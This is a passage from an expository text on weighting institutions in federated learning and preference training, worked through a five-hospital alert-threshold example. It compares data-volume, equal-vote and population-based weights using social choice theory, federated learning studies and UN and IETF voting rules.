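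Size weighting also tends to help with real medical data. In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) trained models on three datasets that keep their original division among hospitals or regions. Compared with equal weights, size weights raised average performance by 3.4 points for heart disease, 0.6 for breast cancer survival and 5.2 for skin lesions. But the heart disease average weighted each hospital by its number of test patients, and the skin lesion score pooled all the test images, so both measures favoured the larger members. Accuracy at the worst-served hospital in the heart disease dataset fell from 66.6% to 63.0%. For skin lesions, the worst-served centre also gained 5 points, so the improvement there wasn't only due to the choice of measure.

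The argument fails when the hospitals pool values. A's 60,000 judgements measure A's *x* more precisely than C's 5,000 measure C's, but both measurements are already precise. If single judgements within a hospital vary with a standard deviation of 10 false alarms, the standard error of the hospital's average is 10/√n, or 0.04 for A and 0.14 for C. Both errors are tiny compared with the gap between A's 4 and C's 20. Another million judgements from A would make the estimate of A's *x* more precise, but would not give C a reason to accept A's value.

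Sample size does matter when a member has asked very few people. If C's 20 came from four judgements, its standard error would be 5, and the other members could fairly doubt that C's staff hold that view. The remedy is to ask more people at C. Cutting C's weight instead would give C less say because the others are unsure what it wants.

### Noise and disagreement in one formula

Donahue and Kleinberg (2023), in *Fairness in model-sharing games*, built a model that includes both sampling noise and true disagreement. Each member tries to estimate a true value of its own. Its samples scatter around that value with an average variance of μ, and the true values differ between members with variance σ². If everyone shares one model with data-volume weights, member *j*'s expected squared error is

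errⱼ = μ/N + σ² · [Σ nᵢ² + (N − nⱼ)²] / N²,

where the sum runs over all the members except *j*. The μ/N term is sampling noise, which shrinks as the pool grows. The other term is the cost of using a model built partly on other members' values, and it is smaller for a member with a larger share of the data. A member that trains alone avoids this cost but has more noise, with an error of μ/nⱼ.

In this example, two hospitals have 100 and 10 samples, and μ is 10. The errors under equal weights, where each hospital's average counts for half, come from the same model.

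| Disagreement (σ²) | Arrangement | Error, 100-sample hospital | Error, 10-sample hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Each trains alone | 0.100 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | Shared, data-volume weights | 0.093 | 0.256 |
| 0.1 | Shared, equal weights | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| 1 | Shared, data-volume weights | 0.107 | 1.744 |
| 1 | Shared, equal weights | 0.775 | 0.775 |

When disagreement is mild, pooling with data-volume weights cuts the small hospital's error by 74% and the large one's by 7%. Even the small hospital should prefer these weights to equal ones, since its own ten samples are too noisy to justify half the weight. When σ² is 1, both hospitals do worse with data-volume weights than they would alone. With two members, both always break even at the same σ², which here is 0.55.

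Equal weights at a σ² of 1 would leave the small hospital better off than it would be alone, at the large one's expense. One way to choose between the schemes is to find the weights that minimise the average error. If each hospital counts once in that average, the large hospital's best weight is its data share of 91% when there is no disagreement. It falls to 85% at a σ² of 0.1 and 65% at 1, and approaches 50% as disagreement grows. If each sample counts once instead, the best weight stays at 91% however much the hospitals disagree. So when disagreement is large, the statistical case for data-volume weights assumes that samples rather than hospitals should count equally, which is what the hospitals need to decide.

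In the five-hospital example, disagreement between hospitals is much larger than sampling noise. The variance of the five *x* values is about 46. If single judgements have a variance of 100, as above, a hospital's sampling variance falls below 46 after three judgements, and every hospital has thousands.

Donahue and Kleinberg also asked how unequal the errors can become, using two definitions of fairness. *Egalitarian fairness* limits the ratio between any two members' errors. They proved that if the largest member has at most *c* times μ/σ² samples, no member's expected error exceeds 2c + 1 times another's. No lower limit is possible, because the ratio for a very large member paired with a very small one can come arbitrarily close to this one. For the two hospitals at a σ² of 0.1, *c* is 1, the limit is 3 and the actual ratio is 2.8. At a σ² of 1, the limit is 21 and the actual ratio is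 16. For the five hospitals, *c* is nearly 28,000, so the limit is more than 55,000.

*Proportional fairness* compares members' errors with the amounts of data they contribute. Errors are exactly proportional when a member with ten times the data has a tenth of the error, as happens when everyone trains alone. Donahue and Kleinberg proved that if every member does at least as well in the pool as alone, the smaller members' errors are never more than proportionally higher. In the example, the small hospital's error is 2.8 times the large one's when both gain from pooling, well under the proportional 10. The ratio reaches 16 only when both would do better alone, and such a pool is unlikely to last if members can leave. Donahue and Kleinberg also proved that the smaller members' errors always stay within the proportional limit if each member gets its own model with the weights that are best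 for it, but the five hospitals have to share one threshold.

These are averages over many possible sets of true values, and in a particular case a small member's value may happen to be close to the pooled one. D has a sixth of A's judgements, but its *x* of 6 is only 1 away from the pooled 7, while A is 3 away and C and E are 13 away. The formula also covers only simple tasks, namely estimating an average and, with plenty of data, linear regression.

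### The argument from desert

The argument from desert depends on why an institution has less data. Donahue and Kleinberg describe two cases in which one hospital has less data than another. In the first, that hospital is smaller and poorer and could not help having less, so a reasonable aim is to bring the two hospitals' errors close together. In the second, the hospitals have similar resources but one made less effort to collect data, so equal errors would fail to reward the one that did the work. The number of records is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to decide which aim is appropriate.

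Judgements per person served are a rough measure of effort in the five-hospital example. A and D each supplied one judgement for every five people they serve, C and E one for every 20, and B one for about every 22. If effort deserves reward, D should get as much weight as A, but data-volume weighting gives it a sixth as much. It also gives B four times C's weight, although B supplied slightly fewer judgements per person. Even judgements per person are an unfair measure for rural hospitals if they have fewer staff per patient.

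A hospital that really did more work still needn't be rewarded with control over values. In the model above, the reward for contributing data is a lower error. When hospitals pool evidence, a lower error gives a hospital better predictions for its own patients without making any other hospital adopt a standard it rejects. But when they pool values, a lower error for A means a threshold closer to the one A wants, and that threshold also applies to the patients of C and E. Donahue and Kleinberg mention other rewards that researchers have proposed, including shares of the profit and access to more powerful versions of the model. The five hospitals could pay A for its annotators' time and choose the weights on other grounds. Votes in proportion to money invested, which a later section covers, raise the same problem.

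A more practical version of the argument is that large contributors need a reason to join. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025), a study of 21 Brazilian hospitals, found that the substantial gains from pooling went mostly to hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. In the two-hospital example, the error of the large hospital, A, falls by only 7% even with data-volume weights and disagreement of 0.1, and equal weights would more than triple it. This gives A bargaining power, and the others may have to concede something to keep its data. But the size of the concession depends on how much they need A, and it would be the same if A's data had cost nothing to collect.

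*Proportional Fairness in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Malekmohammadi and colleagues, 2022) uses "proportional fairness" in a different sense from Donahue and Kleinberg. It defines a result as proportionally fair if no change would give the members a positive average percentage gain in utility. For example, a result is not fair if one of two equally weighted members could gain 2% while the other lost 1%. This definition is closely related to the economist John Nash's solution to bargaining problems, and it protects members from very bad outcomes, because a small cut is a large percentage loss for a member with little utility. But the average still needs weights, and Zhang and colleagues note that the usual choice is nᵢ/N. With those weights, a 1% gain for A would justify a loss of up to 12% for C.

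### Weighting data by its usefulness

The number of records is a crude measure of contribution, since a model learns less from its ten-thousandth routine case than from its tenth rare one. *Development and validation of random-forest based federated ensemble learning algorithms* combined models trained separately at eleven Austrian hospital networks to predict delirium, a state of acute confusion. It measured accuracy as the chance that the combined model gives a patient who develops delirium a higher risk than one who doesn't. With equal weights, the combined model scored 0.794. Weighting each network by its number of delirium cases raised the score to 0.843, close to the 0.855 of a single model trained on all the records together.

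Other schemes measure usefulness during training. In *Fairness and Accuracy in Federated Learning*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2020) replaced size weights with weights based on each member's training accuracy and how often it had taken part. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* describes a competition on brain tumour scans in which adjusting the weights during training also brought benefits.

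A more principled way to value data is the *Shapley value* from game theory. If members join the pool one at a time, a member's Shapley value is how much it improves the model when it joins, averaged over every possible order of joining.

Suppose a model trained on A's data alone scores 30 points better than guessing on some test. C's data alone gives 20 points and so does E's, but the two together still give only 20, because their records are nearly identical. A's data combined with either or both gives 38. The three datasets can be added in six orders. A adds 30 points in the two orders where it comes first and 18 in the other four, an average of 22. C adds 20 when it comes first, 8 when it comes after A but before E, and nothing when it comes after E, which averages 8 over the six orders. E's average is also 8. Weights proportional to these averages are 58% for A and 21% each for C and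 E.

The method thus discounts duplicated data only partly. If C and E merged into one hospital, it would have a value of 14 and a weight of 37%, whereas as separate hospitals they have a combined weight of 42%. An owner of both would therefore gain weight by keeping them separate.

The test itself is a bigger difficulty. When the hospitals disagree about values, somebody has to decide whether the test should count an alert as the right response to a patient with a 10% risk. If the test uses A's standard, the right response is no alert. Training on C's judgements makes the model more likely to alert, which lowers its score, so C's data may even have a negative value. If the test used C's standard, the same would happen to A's data. The hospitals therefore can't use data valuation to decide whose values deserve more weight, because they have to choose a standard before they can calculate the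 value of anyone's data.

### How members can inflate their weight

The simplest way for an institution to gain weight is to overstate its number of records. The server has no access to the records, and *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) points out that it normally uses each member's stated number without checking it. *Federated Learning* (2021) warns that an unreliable member can use a false number to corrupt the way the server combines everyone's updates, in addition to corrupting its own update.

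If C claimed 50,000 judgements instead of 5,000, its weight would rise from 5% to 34% and the pooled *x* from 7 to 11. A weighted median protects the hospitals from an exaggerated *x* but not from an exaggerated count, because C's claim would push A's share below half and move the median from A's 4 to B's 10.

Copying records has a similar effect. If A submitted every judgement twice, its weight would rise from 60% to 75% and *x* would fall to about 5.9, although A had added no information. Duplicates can also be accidental. Malkani found 49 pairs of identical images in a widely used skin lesion dataset. An auditor can catch exact copies, but slightly altered ones are harder to detect.

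Using preference judgements also makes it easy for an institution to increase its weight without faking data. A hospital can't produce more sepsis patients at will, but it can pay people to compare more pairs of answers. C would need 90,000 more judgements to match the other four hospitals combined. At one a minute, that would take 1,500 hours, less than a year's work for one person. Auditors would find nothing wrong, since the judgements would be real.

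A cap on each member's weight limits the damage from inflated numbers without requiring the server to see any data, although members below the cap can still inflate theirs. The hospitals could remove the incentive to inflate by having each one judge the same number of cases, but this would weight them equally.

Engineers have also developed defences against corrupted, or "Byzantine", updates. Some use the median of the members' updates instead of the average, and others discard the most extreme updates first. Weighting by data volume can defeat these defences. In the skin lesion data, one centre holds 53.4% of the training images, and Malkani found that a weighted median adopted that centre's update. Another centre's accuracy was 74.3% under weighted averaging but 43.1% under the weighted median, even though every centre was honest. With a weighted median, A's 60% would give it the same control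 over the five hospitals' model.

Malkani then made the largest centre send corrupted updates. The attack lowered the weighted median's score by 25.1 points and the unweighted median's by 3.8, excluding the effect of losing that centre's honest data. A rule that discarded extreme values without regard to size, then weighted the rest by size, lost only 3.0 points. Malkani therefore recommends keeping size weights out of the filtering step. These experiments assumed that centres report their true sizes, and false reports would make the weighted defences fail sooner.

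Filtering is a particular problem when members pool values, because a filter can't distinguish a faulty update from a sincere one that reflects unusual values. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) acknowledges that discarding outliers may also discard minority perspectives. In the heart disease data, the Swiss hospital, with only 30 training patients, sent the most unusual updates, and unweighted filters reduced its influence to between half and two-thirds of an equal share. In the other two datasets, the filters tended to discount the larger members because their updates were furthest from the rest.

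### What real medical federations weighted

Two of the best-known medical federations weighted institutions by data volume. The Federated Tumor Segmentation project (FeTS) trained a model to outline glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, on scans of 6,314 patients from 71 sites. Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) report in *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* that the server weighted each site's update by the amount of data the site contributed. EXAM, a project of 20 institutions, trained a model to predict how much oxygen patients with suspected COVID-19 would need. Flores, Dayan and colleagues (2021) report in *Federated Learning used for predicting outcomes in SARS-COV-2 patients* that the server weighted each site by its number of local training steps, which depended on the size of its dataset.

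Both projects pooled evidence rather than values. The FeTS sites all followed one protocol for marking tumours, so the project could treat a departure from it as a mistake. One site with only 46 cases had faulty markings, and Pati and colleagues think the shared model didn't suffer because the site was small. Weighting by size helped there, but it would have done more harm if the faulty site had been the largest. The EXAM model learned from what happened to each patient within 24 and 72 hours. Neither project had to decide whose view of a good outcome should prevail, so neither is a precedent for weighting the five hospitals' *x* values by how much data each contributed.

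Even when institutions pool evidence rather than values, the amount of data a site contributes is an imperfect guide to how useful that data is. FeTS more than doubled its data between its preliminary and final models, from 2,471 cases to 6,314, without a significant improvement on scans from sites that took no part in training. In EXAM, models trained at sites with more data tended to work better at other sites, but the correlation was only 0.43 for the 24-hour predictions and 0.62 for the 72-hour ones. Both projects called for better ways to measure what each site contributes, and Flores and colleagues wanted future projects to seek diverse data rather than just more of it.

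Value judgements can still enter a project like EXAM through its records. Its developers trained the model on the oxygen that patients received, as a measure of what patients needed. But early in the pandemic, many doctors gave high-flow oxygen as a precaution, and Flores and colleagues warn that this could have skewed the predictions. Deciding how readily to give a scarce treatment as a precaution is partly a value judgement, much like choosing *x*. If the largest sites were more cautious than the rest, weighting by data volume would have built their caution into the shared model.

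## One vote for each institution

*Equal institutional weighting* gives each of *n* members a weight of 1/n, regardless of its size or how much data it supplied. In the five-hospital example, each hospital has a weight of 20%, the mean *x* is 12, and the alert threshold is 1/13, or 7.7%. A 10% risk now triggers an alert, which it did not under data-volume weights. An 8% risk also triggers one, although hospitals A, B and D, which serve 800,000 of the million people, would all prefer no alert.

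Social choice theorists call the requirement that the result stay the same when two voters swap ballots *anonymity*. If A had reported 20 and C had reported 4, the equally weighted mean would still be 12, but the data-volume mean would rise from 7 to 15.8. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) points out that anonymity excludes every kind of weighted voting. The paper leaves open whether this democratic norm should apply to feedback on AI systems, where some evaluators have more experience and others merely repeat what they have heard.

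Equal weights remove the incentive to inflate data. C gains nothing by claiming 50,000 judgements or by paying for 90,000 more. But it could gain a lot by splitting into two hospitals, because each would get its own vote.

### Three arguments for equal votes

One argument treats the consortium as a contract:

1. Each hospital was free to join or refuse.
2. The agreement holds all of them to the same terms, including the shared threshold.
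3. Parties to the same terms should have an equal say in later decisions under them.

The third premise is doubtful. Free parties often agree to unequal votes, as shareholders do when they invest different amounts. Each hospital is equally free to refuse to join, but it could use that freedom to bargain for any weights at all. The argument is more convincing as a case for equal votes by default. If the agreement doesn't mention votes, a hospital that later wants more than a fifth of them should give the others a reason.

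Another argument for giving each hospital one vote is that a hospital's say should match its responsibility, which doesn't depend on its size. Each hospital has its own tradition of practice and its own legal duty to its patients, and D answers for a missed case as fully as B does, although B is nine times larger. But B has far more patients, so it answers for more cases, even if its duty to each patient is the same as D's.

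The appeal to tradition has a different problem. If C and E follow one protocol written by their owner, they get two votes for a single tradition. A distinct tradition is also a better reason to hear a member than to give it a full vote. Under the United Nations Charter, a country without a seat on the Security Council may join a discussion that specially affects it, but may not vote.

The remaining argument for equal votes is that they prevent domination. With data-volume weights, A wins every majority vote, so the other four depend on its goodwill, which no member should have to accept. With equal votes, any proposal needs three hospitals, so A can't rule alone, but a 40% cap on any member's weight would also prevent that. Equal votes also don't protect large members from small ones. C, D and E serve 250,000 people between them and can outvote A and B, which serve 750,000. The owner of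 C and E needs only one more hospital to win. If C and E always vote together, they are essential to six of the possible winning groups, while A, B and D are essential to two each. This gives the owner half the voting power with 40% of the votes.

### Sovereign equality

The United Nations applies this scheme to countries. Its Charter bases the organization on *sovereign equality*, the principle that states are equal in law however large or powerful they are, and gives each member one vote in the General Assembly. Important questions, including the budget and the admission of new members, need two-thirds of the members present and voting, and other questions need a simple majority. A country that owes two full years of contributions loses its vote, unless the Assembly accepts that it couldn't help falling behind.

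The standard complaint is that very small states count for too much. *The General Assembly*, a book chapter that argues for weighted voting, compares Nauru, with about 13,000 people, to China, with nearly 1.4 billion. Each has one vote, so a person in Nauru has more than 100,000 times the weight of a person in China. Critics also object that the 129 members that pay least could form a two-thirds majority of all 193, yet together they pay 1.633% of the UN budget. The UN Charter's preamble affirms the equal rights "of men and women and of nations large and small", but one ballot can't weight both people and nations equally when nations differ in size.

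The same chapter also gives the case for equal votes. Nations differ in culture, government and experience as well as size, and a minority may notice something that the majority has missed. The chapter explains that the great powers accepted the rule in 1945 because they expected the Assembly mainly to advise, and they kept decisions on peace and security for the Security Council, where five members have a veto. Most Assembly resolutions are still not binding. Larger countries have taken much of their economic business to the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, where votes are weighted.

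The Assembly is therefore a precedent for equal votes in a body with limited powers. But the hospitals' vote on *x* determines which patients a nurse checks, and no second body can overrule it.

### Influence per person served

The hospitals' sizes differ far less than those of countries, but the same calculation applies.

| Hospital | People served | Weight per 100,000 people | Compared with B |
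|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300,000 | 6.7% | 1.5 times |
| B | 450,000 | 4.4% | 1 |
| C | 100,000 | 20% | 4.5 times |
| D | 50,000 | 40% | 9 times |
| E | 100,000 | 20% | 4.5 times |

One person at D has nine times the weight of one at B. For comparison, a citizen of Wyoming has about 70 times the weight of a citizen of California in the United States Senate, according to the chapter on the Assembly.

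Such a gap is easiest to defend when a decision affects each institution about equally. For example, D has as much interest as B in a rule on how much notice a hospital must give before leaving the consortium. The alert threshold affects B more, because B has more patients whose cases could be missed and more nurses whose time false alarms could take up.

The gap might also be fair if each of D's patients had far more at stake than each of B's, which is possible if D is a specialist hospital. But that would require evidence about D's patients, and it wouldn't justify the same gap for a small hospital with ordinary patients. The weights would also be justified, whatever the ratio, if B knowingly accepted them in return for something it wants, such as D's specialist knowledge.

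In this example the gap has a modest effect. Population weights give an *x* of 10 instead of 12, so the choice of scheme matters only for patients whose risk is between 7.7% and 9.1%. D's extra weight lowers *x* and the extra weight of C and E raises it, so the two effects partly cancel out. If D had also wanted 20, equal votes would have given 14.8 and population weights 10.7.

### Splitting and merging

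If the consortium counts C and E as one member because they share an owner, the votes become 4, 10, 20 and 6, and the mean falls from 12 to 10. A patient with an 8% risk then no longer triggers an alert, even though the hospitals have the same patients and opinions as before. The median also falls, from 10 to 8, if the hospitals take the midpoint of the two middle votes. The owner's voting power drops from a half to a quarter.

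Splitting has the opposite effect. If A registered four teaching sites as separate members, the mean would fall from 12 to 9 and the median from 10 to 5. With a fifth site, A would have a majority and the median would be 4, which is what A wants. Countries can also gain votes by splitting. Czechoslovakia had one vote in the General Assembly until 1993, when it became two countries with one vote each.

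Data-volume and population weights don't have this problem. C and E serve 20% of the people whether they count as one hospital or two, so the population-weighted mean stays at 10. Under equal votes, weight per person falls as an institution grows. If an institution divides, each part has more weight per person than the whole did, so the parts together outweigh the whole. The same is true of any scheme based on size that gives small members more than their proportional share, so a consortium can't protect small members this way without also rewarding large ones for splitting.

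### Cloned options and false names

Social choice theorists study duplication of both options and voters. For options, *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) gives the economist Nicolaus Tideman's 1987 definition. A set of options are *clones* if no voter ranks any other option between them. A voting rule is *independent of clones* if removing one clone never changes whether the winner comes from that set or, if the winner is outside the set, which option wins.

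*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* illustrates the problem with a group choosing a restaurant. A Chinese restaurant beats an Indian one by 52% to 48%. Somebody then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, and its supporters split evenly, 26% for each floor. If the option with the most first choices wins, the Indian restaurant now wins with 48%. Under Borda count, near-copies of an answer can instead help it win, as in the earlier colour example. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) describes this as a practical concern for AI, since it's easy to copy a model's answers, or a whole model, and make small changes.

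Theorists use *false-name-proofness* to protect against duplicate voters in a group such as a consortium, which independence of clones doesn't do. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) defines it as the requirement that nobody gains by casting the same ballot more than once, and combines it with *participation*, the requirement that nobody does worse by voting than by staying away.

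Suppose C casts a second copy of its ballot under another name. By false-name-proofness, C doesn't prefer the new result to the old one. By participation, a voter with C's preferences doesn't prefer the old result to the new one. If C is never indifferent between two different results, the old and new results must be the same. Further copies don't change the result either, so a hundred institutions casting the same ballot have the same effect as one.

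Majority voting fails this test, and so does every other deterministic rule that treats all options alike. If hospitals split four to one between two policies, a rule that ignores copies must treat the vote as one against one. Swapping the policies' names leaves the same pair of ballots, so the rule must pick the same winner, but treating the policies alike would require it to switch. Breaking the tie at random doesn't help much. Bonifacio and Fioravanti describe a result by Vincent Conitzer for a stricter test, which also covers extra ballots that differ from the voter's own. The rules that still pass sometimes pick an option at random. Otherwise they draw two options at random, choose the one that all voters prefer, and toss a coin if the voters disagree.

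There are slightly more options when the institutions are choosing a single number. The median resists exaggeration, but Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo (2011), in *False-name-proof Mechanism Design without Money*, show that it doesn't resist false names. If D enrolled two shell hospitals that also reported 6, the reports would be 4, 6, 6, 6, 10, 20 and 20, and the median would fall from 10 to D's own 6. They proved that any efficient and anonymous rule that resists false names has to fix a default in advance. If the reports fall on both sides of the default, the result is the default. If they all fall on one side, the result is the report closest to it. With a default of 9, the five hospitals would get 9 unless they all moved to the same side, so whoever chose the default would in practice have chosen *x*.

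Hospitals rarely need that much protection. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* notes that false names matter in internet votes but not in a show of hands among colleagues, and five hospitals would notice an invented sixth. But C and E are real hospitals with their own buildings, staff and patients, so checking identities can't determine whether they should share one vote or have one each.

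### Repairs and what they cost

The consortium could count votes by owner. It could borrow a definition of related members from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops technical standards for the web. W3C's *Relation of Process Document to Patent Policy and Other Policies* (2023) defines two members as "related" if one is a subsidiary of the other, both are subsidiaries of the same organisation, or they have a contract that affects their participation. Related members have to disclose the connection. A 2017 email from Singer on a W3C mailing list quotes the voting rule at the time, which gave each organisation or group of related members one vote in a working group.

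Counting by owner reduces the weight of C and E from 20% to 12.5% for every 100,000 people they serve. A hospital can also lose its vote when a chain buys it, even if its patients and staff stay the same. If one government owned all five hospitals, they would share one vote, and there would be nothing to pool. The consortium would also have to decide whether a management contract or a large minority stake counts as control.

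A narrower rule merges votes only when related members agree. W3C's *Minutes* (2025) quote such a rule for a body called a Council, where identical ballots from two members with the same affiliation count as one. The participants had found a gap in the wording, because a Council can temporarily include more than two people with the same affiliation. The rule would be easy to avoid if the votes were numbers, since C could report 20 and E could report 21.

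Admission rules control who becomes a member. Under equal votes, every admission reduces the existing members' weights and can shift the result. If a sixth hospital joined with an *x* of 6, each existing weight would drop from 20% to 16.7% and the mean would fall from 12 to 11. Existing members therefore have a reason to judge applicants by how they would vote. The early United Nations had this problem. A new member needs the Security Council's recommendation as well as the General Assembly's approval, and the United States and its allies had a working majority in the Assembly. In the first ten years the Soviet Union cast at least 80 vetoes, mostly against applicants, and only ten countries joined.

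A consortium can reduce this bias by setting fixed entry requirements, such as a period of participation. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, draws ten voting members of its nominating committee at random from eligible volunteers. Duke (2023) explains in *Nominating Committee Eligibility* that one way to qualify is to attend three of the last five meetings, which takes at least eight months. This meant three trips when attendance had to be in person. Now that online attendance counts, more people can afford to take part, but one person could also register under several names. An expensive entry requirement keeps out poor members as well as fake ones. Among hospitals, the poor members would probably be the small rural ones that equal votes are supposed to protect.

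The IETF also allows no more than two committee members from any one organisation. Duke calculated the effect of this cap with 300 honest volunteers. Without it, an attacker would need 365 volunteers for a better than even chance of winning six of the ten places. With it, three organisations would have to conspire and supply 771 volunteers between them, assuming that every honest volunteer comes from a different organisation. But an attacker could get around the cap by paying members of other organisations or lying about affiliations, which the IETF doesn't routinely check.

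For the five hospitals, capping the combined weight of C and E at 30% would give a mean of 10.7, between the 12 from separate votes and the 10 from a single vote. The cap treats C and E as more than one hospital but less than two independent ones. The drawback is that somebody has to choose the cap, and A would argue for 25% while C would argue for 40%.

### Groups as members in preference training

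Equal institutional weighting also appears in preference training as a plain average over groups. When Srewa and colleagues average the groups' scores for an answer, every group has one vote. Their adaptive rule, which a later section covers, becomes this average once the groups' scores are nearly equal.

The result depends on what counts as a group. Srewa and colleagues describe a group as people with similar backgrounds or preferences, and mention age, region and political leaning. In their experiments, however, the groups are countries, and each country's position is the share of its survey respondents who chose each option. They used every country in the survey, so the pollsters' choice of countries also determined the weights.

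An invented example shows how much this can matter. North has 80 million people and South has 20 million, and half of each population is under 45. In North, 50% of the younger people and 30% of the older ones prefer a certain answer. In South, the figures are 90% and 70%. Overall, 48% of all people prefer it. Suppose each client (the federated learning term for a participant) scores the answer by the share of its people who prefer it, and the model gives the answer if the average score is above 50%.

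| Clients | Share preferring the answer in each | Plain average |
|---|---|---|
| North and South | 40%, 80% | 60% |
| Under 45, and 45 or over | 58%, 38% | 48% |
| North, and three regions of South | 40%, 80%, 80%, 80% | 70% |
| Four regions of North, and South | 40%, 40%, 40%, 40%, 80% | 48% |

The model gives the answer when the clients are countries but not when they are age groups, although the people and their opinions are the same. Averaging by age group matches counting individuals only because the two age groups are equal in size. If the developers split the older group into two bands with the same opinions, older people would have two of the three votes and the average would fall to about 45%.

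The arguments for equal votes also fit countries better than age groups. A country can sign an agreement and has legal duties to its people, so the arguments from contract and responsibility at least apply. They don't apply to an age group, which can't sign an agreement and has no such duties. Only the argument about domination carries over, since a small group may need protection from a large one. That argument could justify extra weight for a particular group, but it gives no basis for deciding whether people over 45 form one group or two.

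Borders have a practical advantage because they existed before the project and its engineers can't move them. Engineers can redraw age bands at any time. If software forms clusters from people's preferences, the setting for the number of clusters may determine whether one opinion gets one vote or two. Developers who use such groups could fix the boundaries before they see any scores, then recalculate the average under other reasonable boundaries. If the preferred answer changes, the result depends on the grouping, and the developers would have to defend that grouping to the people who are outvoted because of it.

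## Weighting by the number of people affected

*Population weighting* sets each member's weight by the number of people it serves or represents, or by the number the model will affect. If the five hospitals weight by people served, the mean *x* is 10, as in the earlier comparison of schemes, and the alert threshold is 9.1%, which happens to equal B's threshold.

The main reason to weight by the number of people affected is that people, not records or institutions, bear the harm from a bad threshold. A hospital also can't raise its weight by labelling more cases or by splitting in two. It could still overstate its population, and the hospitals may disagree about which people to count.

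### Whom to count

A hospital *serves* everyone who would go there for treatment, including the majority who won't be admitted this year. It *represents* people only if they have some control over it, for instance by electing its board, so a private hospital could serve 450,000 people without representing any of them. The model *affects* the patients it monitors and the staff who answer its alerts. A consortium can also weight each affected person by how much they stand to lose.

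These counts can differ a lot. Suppose the model monitors 30,000 patients a year at A, 18,000 at B, 10,000 at D, and 4,000 each at C and E. D is a specialist hospital, so an unusually large share of the people it serves are inpatients. Or suppose that each missed case or false alarm does three times as much harm at C and E as elsewhere, because each has only one night nurse and no intensive care unit nearby.

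| Basis for the weights | A | B | C | D | E | Mean *x* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People served | 30% | 45% | 10% | 5% | 10% | 10 | 9.1% |
| Patients monitored | 45.5% | 27.3% | 6.1% | 15.2% | 6.1% | 7.9 | 11.3% |
| People served, with triple harm at C and E | 21.4% | 32.1% | 21.4% | 3.6% | 21.4% | 12.9 | 7.2% |

Either change moves *x* further from 10 than switching to equal institutional weights, which would give 12. A consortium that agrees to "weight by population" therefore still has much to decide.

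### Why power might follow stakes

The usual starting point is the *all-affected principle*. *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) discusses a version in which a person should have a say on a decision if and only if it affects her interests. *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (Goodin, 2007) is a well-known treatment of the idea. The principle determines who has a say but not how much. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* points out that if the right to take part rests on interests, it is far from obvious that everyone's right should be equal.

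Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, conclude that it shouldn't be. They propose that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes", where a person's stake is how much the choice between the options affects her interests. One of their arguments starts from equal respect:

1. The institutions that people share should give equal consideration to everyone's interests.
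2. Some decisions affect certain people far more than others.
3. If everyone has equal power over such a decision, people with little at stake can impose a large loss on people with a lot at stake.
4. A procedure that allows this doesn't give equal consideration to the larger interests.
5. Power should therefore increase with a person's stake.

On this view, "one person, one vote" is a special case for decisions that affect everyone about equally, such as national elections. The fourth premise is the most open to dispute, since someone who thinks equal consideration means an equal chance to be heard and counted would reject it. The argument also shows only that power should rise with stakes, not that it should be exactly proportional to them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept this and treat exact proportionality as a guideline.

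They also argue from autonomy. A person should decide alone about matters that concern only her, and by extension should have more power over a shared decision the more it concerns her.

They also prove a theorem that supports proportional weights more directly. If everyone votes for whichever of two options is better for them, and each vote is weighted by how much better it is for that person, the option with more weighted votes also has the higher total benefit. For example, suppose a policy leaves two people 1 unit worse off each and a third person 5 units better off. A simple majority rejects it by two to one, but the weighted vote accepts it by five to two, and the total benefit rises by 3. Weighted votes also can't produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because they always rank options by total benefit. The weights must be recalculated for every pair of options,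 since a person may care greatly about one choice and hardly at all about the next.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that people still need to vote when the stakes are known, because others often know roughly how much a decision matters to someone without knowing which option she prefers.

A similar calculation applies to the alert threshold. Measure harm in false alarms, so that a missed case at hospital *i* does xᵢ units of harm, and let nᵢ be the number of its patients whose risk is *p*. Alerts for all these patients prevent p Σ nᵢxᵢ units of harm and cause (1 − p) Σ nᵢ units. They reduce total harm if

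(1 − p)/p < Σ nᵢxᵢ / Σ nᵢ.

The right-hand side is the mean *x* weighted by patients, so population weighting minimises total harm if a false alarm is equally bad everywhere, each hospital's *x* is right for its own patients, and the hospitals have the same mix of risks. But nᵢ is the number of patients the model monitors, so this argument supports 7.9 over 10. Missed cases are worse at C, but that alone doesn't justify giving C extra weight, because its *x* of 20 already accounts for it. C deserves extra weight only if false alarms are worse there too, as in the last row of the table.

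### Disputes over who is affected, and how much

The outcome of a decision can determine whom it affects. If the five hospitals choose a low threshold, C may send more patients to the intensive care unit of a sixth hospital, F, but a high threshold would change nothing for F. Whether F deserves a vote therefore depends on the result, and the result may depend on whether F votes.

One solution is to include everyone whom any available option could affect. This is Goodin's expansive reading, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey mention the supposed implication that everybody in the world should have a vote. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* calls Goodin's reading the only coherent one, but argues that the principle then can't set the boundaries of a voting group, which was its original purpose. Weighting by stakes reduces this problem, because people whom a decision barely affects get almost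 no weight. A consortium can also agree on the options first. If the hospitals will consider only *x* values from 4 to 20, the choice affects alerts only for patients with risks between 4.8% and 20%.

Measuring the stakes is harder. The formula above assumed that a false alarm is equally bad everywhere, so C's high *x* means that missed cases are worse at C. But C might have a high *x* because its nurses have time to spare and false alarms cost little there. If a missed case is equally bad everywhere and false alarms differ, the threshold that minimises total harm corresponds to

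x = Σ nᵢ / Σ (nᵢ/xᵢ).

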